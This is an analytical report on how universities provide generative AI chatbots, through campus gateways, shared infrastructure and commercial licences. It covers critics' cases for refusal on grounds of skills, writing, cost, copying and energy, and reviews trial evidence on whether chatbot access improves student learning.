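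Staff are harder to find than GPUs. A shared service needs people to manage logins, monitor faults, update models and answer questions. ESIIL, an environmental data science centre at the University of Colorado Boulder, describes open models as "easier to download than they are to operate". In *How SDSC and CENIC Are Bringing AI Infrastructure to California's Classrooms* (Bruch, 2026), Frank Würthwein, director of the San Diego Supercomputer Center, says that only 14 of California's more than 400 colleges and universities are the kind that might afford a dedicated team. He has an interest in the claim because he runs the shared service he recommends to the rest, but the point is hard to dispute.

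Universities also often can't run the best open models on their own machines, and even those models are some months behind the best commercial ones. A model with 600 billion weights would need about 300 GB even when compressed, more than the two GPUs behind either Purdue service can hold. Users seem to notice quality, since Purdue's 70-billion-weight models accounted for 35–40% of use even though the default was a smaller model.

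Ahmed and colleagues concede that universities shouldn't try to match the big companies. They think local hosting makes most sense where people need a stable model, strict control of data or specialist knowledge.

### Michigan, UMass Amherst, Penn State and Vanderbilt

The University of Michigan opened U-M GPT in August 2023, when most universities were still debating rules. The university limited users to 25 prompts an hour and planned to start charging after 30 September, according to CBS News' *University of Michigan to offer AI tools to U-M community*. Three years later, the service is free and the limit is 75 prompts an hour. It offers OpenAI models through Microsoft's cloud and open models that run on the university's own machines.

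A companion tool, Maizey, answers questions using documents the user supplies. It is free until the end of June 2027. The University of Michigan's *ITS AI Services Pricing* lists a planned allowance of $1,000 per course per term after that. Michigan approved U-M GPT for health records in December 2025, but UC San Diego still bars health records from TritonGPT, so running a gateway doesn't by itself determine how strict a university's data rules are.

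UMass Amherst adapted open-source software to build a platform with models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Cohere and Mistral. According to the university's *GenAI Platform*, it is still a beta version, open to students, faculty and staff.

In April 2026, Pennsylvania State University gave employees access to AI Studio, which offers Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT models in one window. Summer students got access in June, and the university planned to include all students in the autumn. Penn State (2026) promises not to hand over conversations for academic integrity investigations. A university that runs its own system can make that promise itself, though it could also make it in a policy on a licensed chatbot.

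Vanderbilt University has its own platform, Amplify, which its finance staff use to draft emails, sort suppliers and automate spreadsheets. Since January 2026 the university has also offered ChatGPT Edu, according to *Vanderbilt's GenAI Tools* (2026). UCSF replaced its own chat portal with ChatGPT Enterprise. These choices suggest that a university-run gateway does not fully replace a commercial chatbot.

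### Sharing the machines

Colleges that can't staff their own service can join a shared one. California's community colleges have asked the state for a one-time $9 million plus $12 million a year to give all 116 colleges access to CENIC AIR, a network of AI computers. Colleges that join own their machines, while the San Diego Supercomputer Center and CENIC, which runs the state's education network, manage operations, security and support. In March 2026, CENIC AIR had 1,044 GPUs at more than 20 campuses. California Community Colleges' *The Future of Learning and Generative Artificial Intelligence Budget Request* projects that it will handle similar work at "a fraction of the cost of commercial solutions".

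The annual sum is low, about $5.50 for each of the colleges' 2.2 million students, but the request includes no estimate of how many of them the machines could serve at once. The state has not yet granted the money. UC is considering something similar and CSU is having "initial conversations", according to inewsource's *Why CA universities are setting up their own AI data centers* (2026). Both systems are still buying from OpenAI.

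In Germany, GWDG, the joint data centre of the University of Göttingen and the Max Planck Society, developed a service that uses a gateway to connect a web chat page to open models on a supercomputer. *Chat AI* (2024) describes the design, and the team published the code so that others could run their own copies. In April 2026 the state of North Rhine-Westphalia began to supply its universities with open models, including Mistral Small and OpenAI's GPT OSS, through a shared service. The first phase is open only to universities that already use the state's access portal, KI:connect, or are preparing to, according to RWTH Aachen University's *KI:Inferenz.nrw* (2026).

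The Dutch equivalent for teaching, EduGenAI, offers both commercial and open models. SURF and Npuls, a national programme for digital education, intend it for every vocational college and university in the country. Progress has been slow. The pilot was due to run until the end of the 2025–26 academic year. In February, Utrecht University's *EduGenAI* (2026) still described the platform as a trial for teachers, support staff and a limited number of students, and in May the University of Groningen was testing it in two degree programmes. The platform excludes high-risk uses such as marking and fraud detection.

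### The Madrid study

The firmest conclusion against buying everyone the same licence comes from the Universidad Politécnica de Madrid (UPM), one of Spain's largest technical universities. *Beyond Detection* (Díaz, Linio et al., 2026) calls a uniform commercial licence "not viable in the medium term", arguing that paid plans such as ChatGPT Plus or Microsoft 365 Copilot for all staff and students would be prohibitively expensive for a public university and would increase its dependence on a few companies. It concludes that access should depend on a person's role.

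UPM's alternative has three layers. Commercial services, currently from Microsoft and Google, handle general work. Small models on the university's own supercomputing equipment handle sensitive data and jobs that need predictable costs. The third layer monitors use, spending and compliance across the other two. The university hasn't finished building the whole system.

The study offers a useful design but a weak estimate of costs. It gives no prices or budget, and it judges the cost of licences for everyone by the price of individual paid plans. *Building boisestate.ai* (2026), from Boise State University in Idaho, makes a similar calculation, multiplying 30,000 people by $20 a month to get $7.2 million a year. At the rate Colorado negotiated, the bill would be about $600,000. Neither the study nor Boise State has shown that a negotiated licence is unaffordable.

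Paying by usage has risks too. Díaz and colleagues warn that metered costs "can escalate quickly and unpredictably" if nobody monitors them. Boise State sets quotas by role for this reason, but a student who reaches the quota is in much the same position as one who has run out of free ChatGPT messages.

Universities seem to have thought less about how to run generative AI tools than about whether to allow them. Díaz and colleagues coded 91 university policies, most of them American, and found that only 15 dealt with operational matters such as budgets and infrastructure.

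### Weaker tools, upkeep and users who leave

Most people who try a campus chatbot have already used a commercial one. Boise State's developers say users compare their platform with $20-a-month products that they think of as unlimited. Campus chatbots can also run on older models. The University of Michigan's *U-M GPT System Prompts* for April 2026 listed the service's model as GPT-4.1, whose training data ended in June 2024. Michigan has since upgraded the service to GPT-5.5. UMass Amherst's guide still lists GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, though the platform may now have newer models.

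Defenders can reply that a gateway's design doesn't cause this lag, because a gateway can offer a new model as soon as the supplier sells access to it and the university agrees to pay. But companies increasingly sell products built around their models, and a plain chat window doesn't reproduce those. Some universities now connect these products too. Michigan offers Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, through its own system, and UC San Diego's gateway works with Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

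Upkeep is harder to solve. Purdue found that new releases of its open-source chat software sometimes conflicted with or duplicated changes its own staff had made. By 2026, Boise State's platform had 13 contributors and more than 1,300 recorded code changes but was still in beta. Its developers suggest that AI coding tools may have made building cheaper relative to buying, and they have published their code for other public institutions. That would help a university with a few good engineers, but a small college would still need staff to provide support when the service fails.

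A gateway doesn't end a university's dependence on large companies. Boise State's runs on Amazon's cloud, and most of the open models in these services come from companies, including Meta and OpenAI. But a supplier can't withdraw weights that a university has already downloaded, and a university with a working gateway can switch suppliers without retraining its users.

If a campus chatbot disappoints people, they can go back to their personal accounts, and the university loses the control it built the system to gain. *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (Hannig, Trappen et al., 2025) reports a survey of 526 students and employees at a German university that offers its own version of a commercial model. The 116 who regularly used both the campus chatbot and ChatGPT trusted the campus one more, thought it more private and noticed fewer hallucinations from it.

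This is only partly reassuring. The campus chatbot differed from a commercial one mainly in its interface, which carried the university's logo and colours, so some of the extra trust may have come from the branding. Those 116 people were also still using ChatGPT. One institution at the Dutch workshop counted about 3.5 million automated requests a month from its network to commercial AI suppliers.

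Ahmed and colleagues therefore recommend a mixture of local, shared and commercial services, with rules about which work belongs on each. But a university then has to pay for both licences and engineers, and people still have to know which service to use before they paste anything in.

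## The case for holding back or refusing

Some academics and students think a university shouldn't offer a chatbot at all, or not yet. They argue that students can already open a free one in seconds, so a university that buys nothing takes little away from anyone. If it does buy one, it puts its name to the product, pays for it every year and makes it harder for lecturers to ask students to work without it. These critics conclude that a university should have good evidence of benefit before it signs, which UNSW's pilot, for one, did not supply.

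Shah, Stroupe and colleagues (2026) point out in *Refusing Educational Technology* that researchers test a new drug for years before it reaches patients, while education tends to adopt technology first and question it later. They write mainly about schools, and the comparison is weaker for undergraduates, who are adults and chose chatbots for themselves. But it still fairly describes how universities have bought chatbots.

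### Refusing, waiting and buying only for some courses

Some critics object on principle. In June 2025, Olivia Guest and Iris van Rooij, cognitive scientists at Radboud University, and about 30 colleagues addressed an open letter to all Dutch universities, *Stop the Uncritical Adoption of AI Technologies in Academia* (2025). They asked universities to keep AI out of their software, to reconsider financial ties with AI companies and to ban AI in student assignments, as they already ban essay mills. More than 2,000 people have signed. Guest wrote in July 2026 that Radboud's executive board had not replied after a year.

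That September, Guest, Suarez and colleagues (2025) developed the letter into a paper, *Against the Uncritical Adoption of 'AI' Technologies in Academia*. It sets five conditions for using AI, which an academic's summary on the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona website lists as honesty, scrupulousness, transparency, independence and responsibility. Researchers would have to disclose their use of AI, choose open-source tools validated for the specific task, stay free of company agendas and avoid harm to people and the environment. A small open model that a laboratory had tested for one job might meet these conditions, but ChatGPT could not. Most of the models that universities host themselves would probably fail too, because their developers publish the weights but not the training data.

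Teachers in several countries signed a second letter in July 2025, *An open letter from educators who refuse the call to adopt GenAI in education* (2025). It had 1,061 verified signatures by late November. The signers promise not to use generative AI to mark work, give feedback or design courses, and not to rewrite a curriculum to fit in AI literacy. They ask their employers to respect that choice, and they say students should have the same right. Their request is easier to grant than the Dutch demand for a ban on students' use, which someone would have to enforce.

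Other critics would accept a chatbot once certain conditions are met. The clearest example concerns the University of Colorado's contract for ChatGPT Edu. In March 2026 a member of the Boulder campus's Faculty Assembly proposed a *Resolution to Postpone Deployment of ChatGPT Edu* (2026), which asked the campus to wait until after its short May term and to apply the data rules it already used for Microsoft Copilot. It would also have barred lecturers from putting student work into the chatbot until the university fixed problems in the contract and the faculty adopted an ethics policy and approved training. The assembly set the resolution aside on 2 April. By then the university system had already delayed student access until at least 14 August at its Faculty Council's request, as Axios' *CU delays ChatGPT access for students* (2026) reported. Staff got their accounts on 31 March as planned.

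A third group would pay for AI only where it seems most useful, in research and advanced courses. The assembly's *Synthesis of OpenAI Contract Comments* (2026), which summarises academics' comments from an April survey, says the largest benefits are likely to be in advanced courses that involve research. It recommends not renewing the contract and spending the money on training and on the best available models for courses whose teachers ask for them. The survey drew 207 responses, and *Responses to Open AI survey* (2026) describes the faculty as "broadly skeptical". People who dislike a contract are more likely to answer a survey about it, so the number of sceptics matters less than the proposal, which is practical and probably cheaper.

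Some objections extend to research. *The indiscriminate adoption of AI threatens the foundations of academia* (2026) argues that academia exists to advance knowledge for humans, and that scientists who hurry to automate it undermine their own purpose.

### Lost skills

People still learning a subject usually can't spot the chatbot mistakes that someone who knows it often would. Aaron Gluck, a doctoral student in computer science, and other students and academics who work on language technology wrote a letter opposing the University of Colorado's contract with OpenAI. About 800 people had signed it by late March, according to Boulder Reporting Lab's *CU delays student access to ChatGPT after backlash over $2M OpenAI deal* (2026). Gluck told the student newspaper that a person who hands a task to a chatbot switches from doing the work to checking it, and that students who can't check well may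 overestimate their own ability (Montgomery's *University of Colorado Boulder signs $2 million deal with OpenAI* (2026)).

Guest similarly argues in Radboud University's *Opposing the inevitability of AI at universities is possible and necessary* that students who learn through automation won't be able to solve problems when something breaks. Guest expected breakdowns to be frequent, and that part of the argument has become weaker as the models have improved. Gluck's version remains more convincing because a more reliable chatbot gives a student even less reason to work through the problem.

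Critics have some evidence, though much of it is indirect. In NPR's *This big university system is embracing AI* (2026), a computer science student at San José State University said AI had become a crutch in coding assignments and a way to avoid learning the basics. Patti Taylor, who teaches writing at USC and helped write a letter by 12 professors against its OpenAI deal, cited research in which doctors became worse at detecting cancer after about three months of heavy AI use (Daily Trojan's *Faculty criticize USC's OpenAI partnership*). Those doctors were using software that reads medical images and were losing a skill they already had, whereas students may never acquire the skills they are supposed to learn.

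Defenders reply that the result depends on how people use the tool. *Against the “Against”* (2025), a post on the blog Replication Index by an academic who trains students in psychology, argues that Guest and colleagues treat all use as uncritical. Students can question a chatbot about a statistical model, get help with a text written for specialists or practise arguing against it. In California State University's survey, 64% of students said AI had helped their learning and about 35% said it had harmed it. But people are poor judges of how much they have learned, and 65% of them doubted that AI was benefiting education overall. Shah and colleagues find no consistent evidence that generative AI helps students learn, and cite several studies in which it did harm.

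### Writing as thinking

Teachers of writing also object that chatbots do work students need to do themselves. An undergraduate essay has almost no value as a product. Students write one because putting an argument into words forces them to find out whether they have one. Kate Levin, who teaches writing at USC and signed the letter there, says that ChatGPT now does the brainstorming, thinking and writing through which students used to develop critical thinking. According to the Dutch letter, academic training is supposed to teach people to deal with problems nobody has solved before, not to finish quickly.

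The strongest objection to refusing AI comes from people who write in a second language. The Replication Index author is not a native speaker of English and uses AI to polish papers so that reviewers judge the ideas rather than the fluency. English dominates academic publishing, and native speakers have always had this advantage without having to work for it. It would be hard to tell such a writer that refusing the tool is the ethical choice.

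But using AI to polish a finished draft is different from using it to write one. Jennifer Trainor, an English professor at San Francisco State University, has students brainstorm and draft by hand in class, then lets them edit with AI as long as they reflect on what it changed. Second-language writers keep most of the benefit, and students still do most of the thinking. This works less well without a teacher in the room. In Cognitive Bleed's *“Uncritical AI Adoption” vs. the Gain Equation*, a newsletter article that argues against abstaining from AI, a writing teacher recalls showing a workshop how LLMs break basic rules of good sentences. Three of the four teams still chose to leave all the revising to AI.

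AI also helps some disabled students. *A dirty secret in disguise* (DeHoyos, 2026), an opinion piece that otherwise criticises the OpenAI contract, reports that California State University, Long Beach, transcribes speech for them with AI and that the University of Tennessee, Knoxville, has offered an AI note-taking service since 2022. These are specialised tools, and a university can provide them without buying a general chatbot for everyone. Anyone who proposes a flat ban on AI, however, should say how it would treat these students. An exemption that depends on registering a disability would miss students who have never been diagnosed or don't want to declare a disability.

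### Company influence and the lecturer's rules

Guest and van Rooij compare AI companies with the tobacco industry, which paid for university research and then cited it to claim that smoking was healthy. AI companies fund a lot of research on AI. Oxford's programme on the social effects of generative AI, which OpenAI helps to fund, is the kind of arrangement they mean. DeHoyos reports that California State University's AI workforce board includes OpenAI, which sold the university its chatbot, along with Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. NPR obtained an internal planning document from December 2024 that described the partnership as "a huge branding opp[ortunity]".

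The tobacco comparison works for research funding but poorly for chatbots themselves. Cigarettes do a student no good however carefully they are used, while a chatbot can be useful to someone who knows what to ask it. Universities also do not need to refuse chatbots to deal with industry funding, because they can buy a company's software and still decline its research money.

The effect on teaching is harder to avoid. Scott Ritner, a political scientist at Boulder, bans AI in class and expects students to object that the university provides it. The university also provides the library, which he would never ban, so the objection will sound reasonable to them. The Boulder Faculty Assembly collected comments with the same complaint, that the contract amounts to an endorsement no syllabus statement can overcome.

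Colorado answers that teachers remain in control of their courses. Formally they do, and universities have always supplied things that students may not use in an exam, including library books and calculators. Those rules work because someone watches the exam. Jed Brown, a computer scientist at Boulder who also asks students not to use chatbots, admits to having "no enforcement mechanism", but that would be true without the licence too. The licence may still weaken a rule that depends on trust. How much is unknown, but a university could investigate by surveying students in AI-free courses before and after the launch.

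A student at Boulder told Bucket List Community News about instructors who relied on chatbots and couldn't answer questions about their own assignments because they hadn't written the instructions. Critics of the contract list misuse by instructors among their four main concerns, along with privacy, academic integrity and the normalising of corporate tools.

### Money during staff cuts

In early 2025, California State University agreed to pay OpenAI about $17 million while several of its campuses were cutting jobs. Martha Kenney and Martha Lincoln, who teach at San Francisco State, contrasted the contract with the cuts in a petition, *Cancel ChatGPT Edu. Invest in Humans*. Sonoma State had laid off 46 academics and closed six departments in January 2025, and San Francisco State had lost 615 lecturers in two years. They asked the chancellor to let the contract lapse and spend the savings on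 jobs. More than 3,000 people signed, over 1,600 of them with ties to the university, according to the Institute for Policy Studies' *How Cal State Became Ground Zero for the Fight Over AI*. The university renewed the contract anyway, at $13 million a year.

Kenney estimated that $1 million a month would pay for around 100 tenure-track jobs (Xpress Magazine's *A conversation with Martha Kenney and Martha Lincoln*). That is about $120,000 a year each, which is plausible. Those jobs would matter a great deal to the departments that kept them, but they would have replaced less than a fifth of the lecturers San Francisco State alone had lost. The contract cost roughly $25 a year for each student and employee, so it did not cause the budget crisis, and cancelling it would not have ended the crisis.

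The petition's claim that ChatGPT Edu differs from the free version only in privacy and security is less convincing. Montgomery reported that free users in March 2026 got ten messages every five hours on the main model before ChatGPT moved them to a smaller one, so the fairness argument for a licence still has some basis.

But the critics could have cited stronger evidence from the university's own survey. In it, 84% of students said they used ChatGPT. Only about a quarter of those used the version the university had paid for, while most used the free one. Ed Clark, the system's chief information officer, replied to the petition that majorities reported a positive effect from AI and that an advisory committee of students, faculty and staff had unanimously recommended renewal. Neither point explains why so many students didn't use the paid version.

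USC laid off more than 1,000 people in the autumn of 2025. The 12 professors wrote that the university was buying students "a pretty toy" after telling them it couldn't afford the people they trusted. USC called the deal the best value available but did not tell the student newspaper what it cost, so nobody outside the administration can do the same calculation as Kenney.

### Copied work

Developers trained the leading models on enormous quantities of books, articles and art, much of it without asking the authors. Educators who refuse generative AI say that a university that promotes these products asks its students to violate the spirit of academic integrity. Whether the copying was legal doesn't settle this, because universities hold students to a stricter standard than copyright law and can fail them for using someone's ideas without credit. Writing scholars such as Sano-Franchini say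 that companies have also taken from the low-paid workers who label data and test models.

The objection also applies to open models that a university hosts itself, since the educators name Meta's downloadable Llama models alongside ChatGPT. Defenders can point out that the copying has already happened and that a student's next prompt takes nothing more from any author. This defence is weaker for a contract worth millions, which rewards the company for how it built the product.

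Many academics who accept this argument use the tools anyway. Shah and colleagues quote a university syllabus that calls LLMs a theft of labour and then encourages students to use them to do better work in less time. They ask what the criticism was for. In *A reflection on generative AI and university*, a member of Groningen's university community admits to the same inconsistency and suggests treating students who object like vegetarians, whom nobody would make eat a steak in class. The request is modest, but it conflicts with one advantage of a campus licence, which is that lecturers can set exercises that need the chatbot. Students who object would need another way to earn the marks.

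### Energy

Critics say that buying a chatbot undermines universities' climate targets. The executive committee of UC Riverside's college of humanities, arts and social sciences told the campus senate that adopting AI without considering those targets would contradict the university's values (Barish, 2026, a collection of committee responses). In California State University's survey, 80% of students worried about AI's effect on the environment.

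Brown estimated that Colorado's contract would add 138,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, about 1.5 times what the Boulder campus now emits. The estimate is unsound. As Montgomery reports it, Brown took the contract's 100,000 users as 0.03% of the American population and assigned them that share of national emissions, which ignores how much they use a chatbot. The calculation also seems to be missing a step, because 0.03% of all American emissions would be around ten times as much. The comparison with Boulder is also flawed, because the contract's users are spread across four campuses.

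Google's paper *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth et al., 2025) puts the median Gemini text prompt at 0.24 watt-hours, including idle machines and cooling. If all 100,000 Colorado users sent 36 prompts a week throughout the year, the rate in UNSW's pilot course, they would use about 45 megawatt-hours, roughly as much electricity as four American homes. Long documents, models that reason at length and agents use far more than the median prompt, and Google's figure leaves out training. But even if the true figure were 100 times higher, the emissions would be less than 1% of Boulder's 2019 total. Much of that use would happen even without a licence.

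The environmental argument is the weakest one against a campus chatbot, although many students find it persuasive. It is stronger against the industry as a whole, whose data centres compete with local people for power and water. A university that cares about this could ask suppliers for their energy figures before signing a contract. Colorado instead advises users to optimise their prompts. Brown calls this "classic greenwashing", and is right, since the saving would be tiny.

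### Whether adoption is inevitable

Guest and colleagues said they wrote their paper partly because nobody treated rejecting AI as a valid position. Chatbots had arrived in Microsoft Office through software updates, and neither academics nor their employers had a say. In the 2026 version, they also reject the ideas that everyone must embrace the future and that all students either cheat or need AI. In California, Kenney similarly asks that refusal at least be "on the table".

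Failed predictions about earlier classroom technology give some support to holding back. Shah and colleagues recall Thomas Edison's claim in 1913 that silent films would soon replace schoolbooks, and a prediction in 1984 that the computer would "blow up the school". The comparison is limited, because teachers had to be persuaded to show films, whereas students took up chatbots without being asked. Shah and colleagues concede that the spread of generative AI through society is virtually impossible to stop, but they deny that schools and universities must therefore adopt it.

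Administrators reply that people already use chatbots. More than 28,000 people had opened ChatGPT accounts with Boulder email addresses before the University of Colorado signed its ChatGPT agreement, and the campus provost, Ann Stevens, argued in *Provost Ann Stevens answers questions on CU system-ChatGPT agreement* (2026) that staying out would not shield the university. This is a strong argument against a ban but a weaker one for buying a licence, since students also use energy drinks and essay mills, and nobody proposes that universities buy those for them.

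Employers' demands are the other common reason for thinking universities have no choice. Brad Erickson, who teaches liberal studies at San Francisco State and leads its union chapter, told the American Association of University Professors that skills in a particular technology go out of date but a broad education doesn't (AAUP's *Cal State’s War on Working-Class Education*).

Some critics go further and doubt that any set of rules could contain the harm. The clearest statement of this view is an AI-generated memo from UC Riverside's Committee on Academic Freedom. The memo argues that some harms are "not remediable through governance alone", because features that begin as optional become part of the infrastructure, and that for undergraduate teaching the responsible policy may be not to adopt. The committee was responding to a report on AI by a university-wide senate group. Three members were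 convinced that an AI had written the report and thought answering it was a waste of faculty time, so they supported sending an AI-generated reply. The other two raised no concerns.

The argument deserves an answer whoever produced it, and the chatbots that came with Microsoft Office are a good example of what it describes. But the memo isn't evidence of what Riverside's academics think. Other Riverside committees gave milder responses. The medical school's committee warned against getting locked into Google, the educational policy committee was generally supportive, and the natural sciences committee wanted to know more about the tools it already had.

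### If trials showed that students learn more

Shah and colleagues suggest that anyone refusing a technology should ask what evidence would change their mind. If several good trials found that students with a chatbot learned more, and could still do the work without it months later, the argument about lost skills would fail. Those who want to wait would lose their main reason, although they could still insist on a better contract. The argument about writing would still hold in courses that teach students to compose an argument unaided, because gains in statistics would not show that chatbots help students learn to do that.

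If chatbots did help students learn, the objection about money would no longer be that the university was buying a toy. The university would still have to compare what students gained from the chatbot with what they would have gained from the lecturers it could have kept. The objections to copied work and company influence don't depend on whether students learn. A university can reduce the influence by running open models and refusing companies' research money, but it can't undo the copying, so someone who objects to that on principle would still refuse to use chatbots however good the results were.

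If the trials showed that chatbots were harmful, universities that had held back would have saved money and avoided endorsing the product. They would still have to deal with students who used free chatbots for their coursework.

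## Does access to a chatbot help students learn?

Researchers have run dozens of trials of chatbots with students, and the results range from large gains to clear losses. Much of the disagreement arises because the trials measure different things. Some measure assisted performance, meaning how well students do while they have the tool. Others take the tool away and test what students can still do, which is closer to what a university means by learning. Yan, Greiff and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI*, compare the difference between performance and learning to cramming, where a student can do well in a test the next day and soon forget most of the material.

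In a trial of ChatGPT Edu, 1,053 first-year students at a European university had 45 minutes to write advice on selling the university shop's merchandise to alumni (Asirvatham, Betti and colleagues, 2026, *Training novices to think, or giving them LLMs*). Markers rated the advice on a five-point scale. Students without ChatGPT averaged about 2.1, and students with it averaged 0.86 points more. This is a good example of assisted performance, because ChatGPT can write decent marketing advice on its own and the higher marks are weak evidence of the students' own ability. Other students played a short game that taught causal reasoning. Their ideas were more varied and better explained, but their marks were no higher. Some of the authors work for OpenAI.

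Reviews that combine many studies often mix the two kinds of result. They report effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores are spread. In a class of 100, a gain of 0.2 SD would move a student from the middle to about 42nd place. In *Can ChatGPT as a generative AI tool enhance university student*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2025) estimated ChatGPT's effect on university students' achievement at 0.96 SD, which would move the same student to about 17th. That is hard to believe as a measure of learning. Yan and colleagues criticise a similar review of 69 studies for presenting academic performance as learning.

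The estimates shrink when researchers focus on what students learned. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) combined 14 trials that tested students without AI and found an average gain of 0.19 SD. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026), which covers programming courses, found a gain of 0.14 SD that was not statistically distinguishable from zero, though some of its studies let students use AI during the test.

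### What students think they have learned

Most students in California State University's survey said AI had helped them learn, but they could not know how they would have done without it. In a trial at Middlebury College in Vermont, Contractor and Reyes found that AI raised test scores by 3.9 percentage points. At the end, students who had worked without AI guessed that it would have raised their scores by 25.5 points. Those who had used it guessed that it had raised theirs by 3.0, so experience may correct the exaggeration. Students with access to AI rated their own knowledge no higher than the other students did, even though they had scored better.

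Students' confidence can also rise without any gain in scores. UMass Amherst's *One Class Used AI, One Didn’t. Their Exam Scores Were the Same* describes two sections of an economics course taught by Christian Rojas, who encouraged the 29 students in one to use AI with guidance and barred the 28 in the other from using it. The students with AI became more engaged and confident, but the two sections had the same exam scores. With groups this small, the study could easily have missed a modest gain. Still, a survey of the section that used AI would have made the tool look more useful than the exam did.

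### School mathematics in Turkey

The best-known evidence of harm is *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), which the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published in 2025. Its trial took place in autumn 2023 at a large Turkish high school, with nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classrooms. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that the pupils had four 90-minute mathematics sessions, covering about 15% of the course. In each session they practised a topic and then took an exam without any aids.

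During practice, one group had an ordinary chat window running GPT-4, which was OpenAI's best model at the time. A second group had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but drew on teachers' advice and gave hints instead of answers. A control group had only its usual materials, such as the textbook.

KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that pupils with the plain chatbot solved 48% more practice problems correctly than the control group, and those with the tutor solved 127% more. In the exam, the plain-chatbot group scored 17% lower than the control group, while the tutor group scored about the same as the control group.

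A practice score can go up while learning goes down because the score includes the chatbot's work. For example, one pupil might solve ten problems alone, while another gets fifteen right but copies eight of them from the chatbot. The second pupil would score 50% higher after working through only seven problems. If exam results depend on how many problems a pupil has worked through, the first pupil will do better. Bastani and colleagues explain their result similarly, arguing that pupils used GPT-4 as a crutch.

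Contractor and Reyes convert the loss to 0.19 SD, which is about five percentage points on an exam where the control group averaged roughly 31%. Pupils took the exam in the same session as the practice, as Ansari (2026) notes in *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence*, so the trial doesn't show how much they remembered later. They were also schoolchildren, and undergraduates may have more reason to care about understanding the subject.

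GPT Tutor's safeguards prevented the harm, but pupils who used it did no better in the mathematics exam, even though they had solved more than twice as many practice problems.

### Trials with university students

The most impressive result for a chatbot comes from a physics course at Harvard. Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2025) built a tutor on GPT-4, gave it correct solutions written in advance, and had it lead students through problems one step at a time (*AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*). The 194 students each learned one topic with the tutor at home and another in class, where they worked on problems in groups. With the tutor, their median learning gain was about twice as large, and they typically took less time.

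The comparison was demanding because active classes like these usually teach better than lectures. But the trial covered only two lessons, and students were tested immediately afterwards. The students were also new to the topic, and they used a tool that specialists had built around the lesson, whereas campus chatbots are not prepared this way.

Contractor and Reyes tested something closer to what students use. In spring 2025 they gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to read about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. About half could use ChatGPT, running GPT-4o. Everyone then took a test, and about a week later they took another test and wrote another essay, all without help. Students allowed to use ChatGPT scored 7.2 percentage points higher on the first test (0.28 SD) and 3.9 points higher on the second (0.21 SD). If ChatGPT had no effect, chance would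 still produce a gap at least as large as the second one about one time in fifteen.

Some students with ChatGPT broke the rules in the first test, and Contractor and Reyes estimate that this explains about a fifth of the gain. Nobody broke the rules in the second test. A larger limitation is that students had little to gain from finishing early. In ordinary coursework, a student who lets ChatGPT write the essay can spend the time saved on something else. Contractor and Reyes therefore don't claim that AI raises learning overall.

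Trials elsewhere gave mixed results. The table shows several that Contractor and Reyes collected, all ending in a test without AI.

| Subject and place | Students | Help from AI | Result compared with students without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, Munich | 275 | ChatGPT, or a tutor that gave step-by-step support | −0.01 SD with ChatGPT; −0.07 SD with the tutor |
| Esperanto, Nottingham | 572 | ChatGPT, with or without written advice on using it to learn | 0.04 SD without advice; −0.12 SD with it |
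| Microeconomics, Berlin | 334 | Tutor based on the textbook, available at once or after ten minutes | 0.34 SD at once; 0.13 SD after the delay |
| Construction engineering | 95 | AI assistant, with or without a structured way of prompting it | 0.09 SD without the structure; 0.86 SD with it |
| Orthopaedics, Jinan | 110 | ChatGPT for a week's revision | 0.40 SD |

Advice made the Nottingham students paste in fewer questions but did not raise their scores, and the Munich tutor did no better than ordinary ChatGPT.

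In the Berlin trial, reported in *AI tutoring enhances student learning without crowding out reading effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke made some students read for ten minutes before they could open the tutor. These students learned less than those who could use it from the start, which is evidence against always making students try alone first. However, the tutor answered questions about a set text and did not produce work for the students to hand in.

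### Tutors that lecturers design

*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial, which covered whole courses and found that chatbots designed by instructors helped students learn. The researchers recruited 42 instructors between spring 2025 and spring 2026, and the trial had 7,200 students, mostly in subjects such as statistics, data analysis and supply chain management. Each instructor proposed an AI tool for their course. The researchers then randomly chose which courses would introduce their tools immediately and which would wait at least a term.

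The instructors built coaches that asked questions, tutors for exam practice, simulated companies for role-play and assistants that answered questions about the course. The researchers measured how much each course's exam results had changed from earlier terms, then compared the changes in courses that had the new tools and courses still waiting for them. They counted only exams that students took under supervision and without AI. The tools raised scores by 0.32 SD in the analysis of individual students and by 0.26 SD in the analysis of whole classes.

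Students in the waiting courses could presumably still use ChatGPT on their own, so the trial measures what a lecturer's tool adds to the chatbots students already have. Universities need this comparison, but it is also a reason not to cite the result in favour of a general licence. The trial's rules also excluded proposals that merely allowed ChatGPT for homework.

The true effect on students could plausibly be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.59 SD. The researchers dropped ten course terms because students might have used AI in the exams. The rule was sensible, but they had not registered it in advance. The instructors volunteered, and some of the gain may have come from the extra thought they gave their courses. The trial was too small to show which types of tool worked.

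Students mostly liked the tools. About 16 times as many said the AI had improved the course as said it had worsened it, but formal course evaluations did not improve. Use was uneven, and one instructor said that "some people used it a lot, while the rest used it once".

Li and colleagues think their results were better than others because teachers, not researchers or administrators, designed the tools. They contrast their trial with a 2026 university trial of an AI tutor built into courses, which they group with the negative findings. Their explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by giving some courses a standard tutor.

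*Guidance Over Adoption* (Gallegos, 2026) reports a smaller experiment in Chile that tested both encouraging students to use a chatbot and explaining how to use it. Gallegos built an assistant for an econometrics course at Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez, using ten semesters of teaching materials. Before the midterm exam, a random third of about 300 students got emails encouraging them to use it. Their marks did not improve. Before the final, a random half got three emails explaining how to use it as a tutor, with prompts for practice questions and advice to check its answers. Those students scored 0.21 standard deviations higher and were 12 percentage points more likely to pass the exam.

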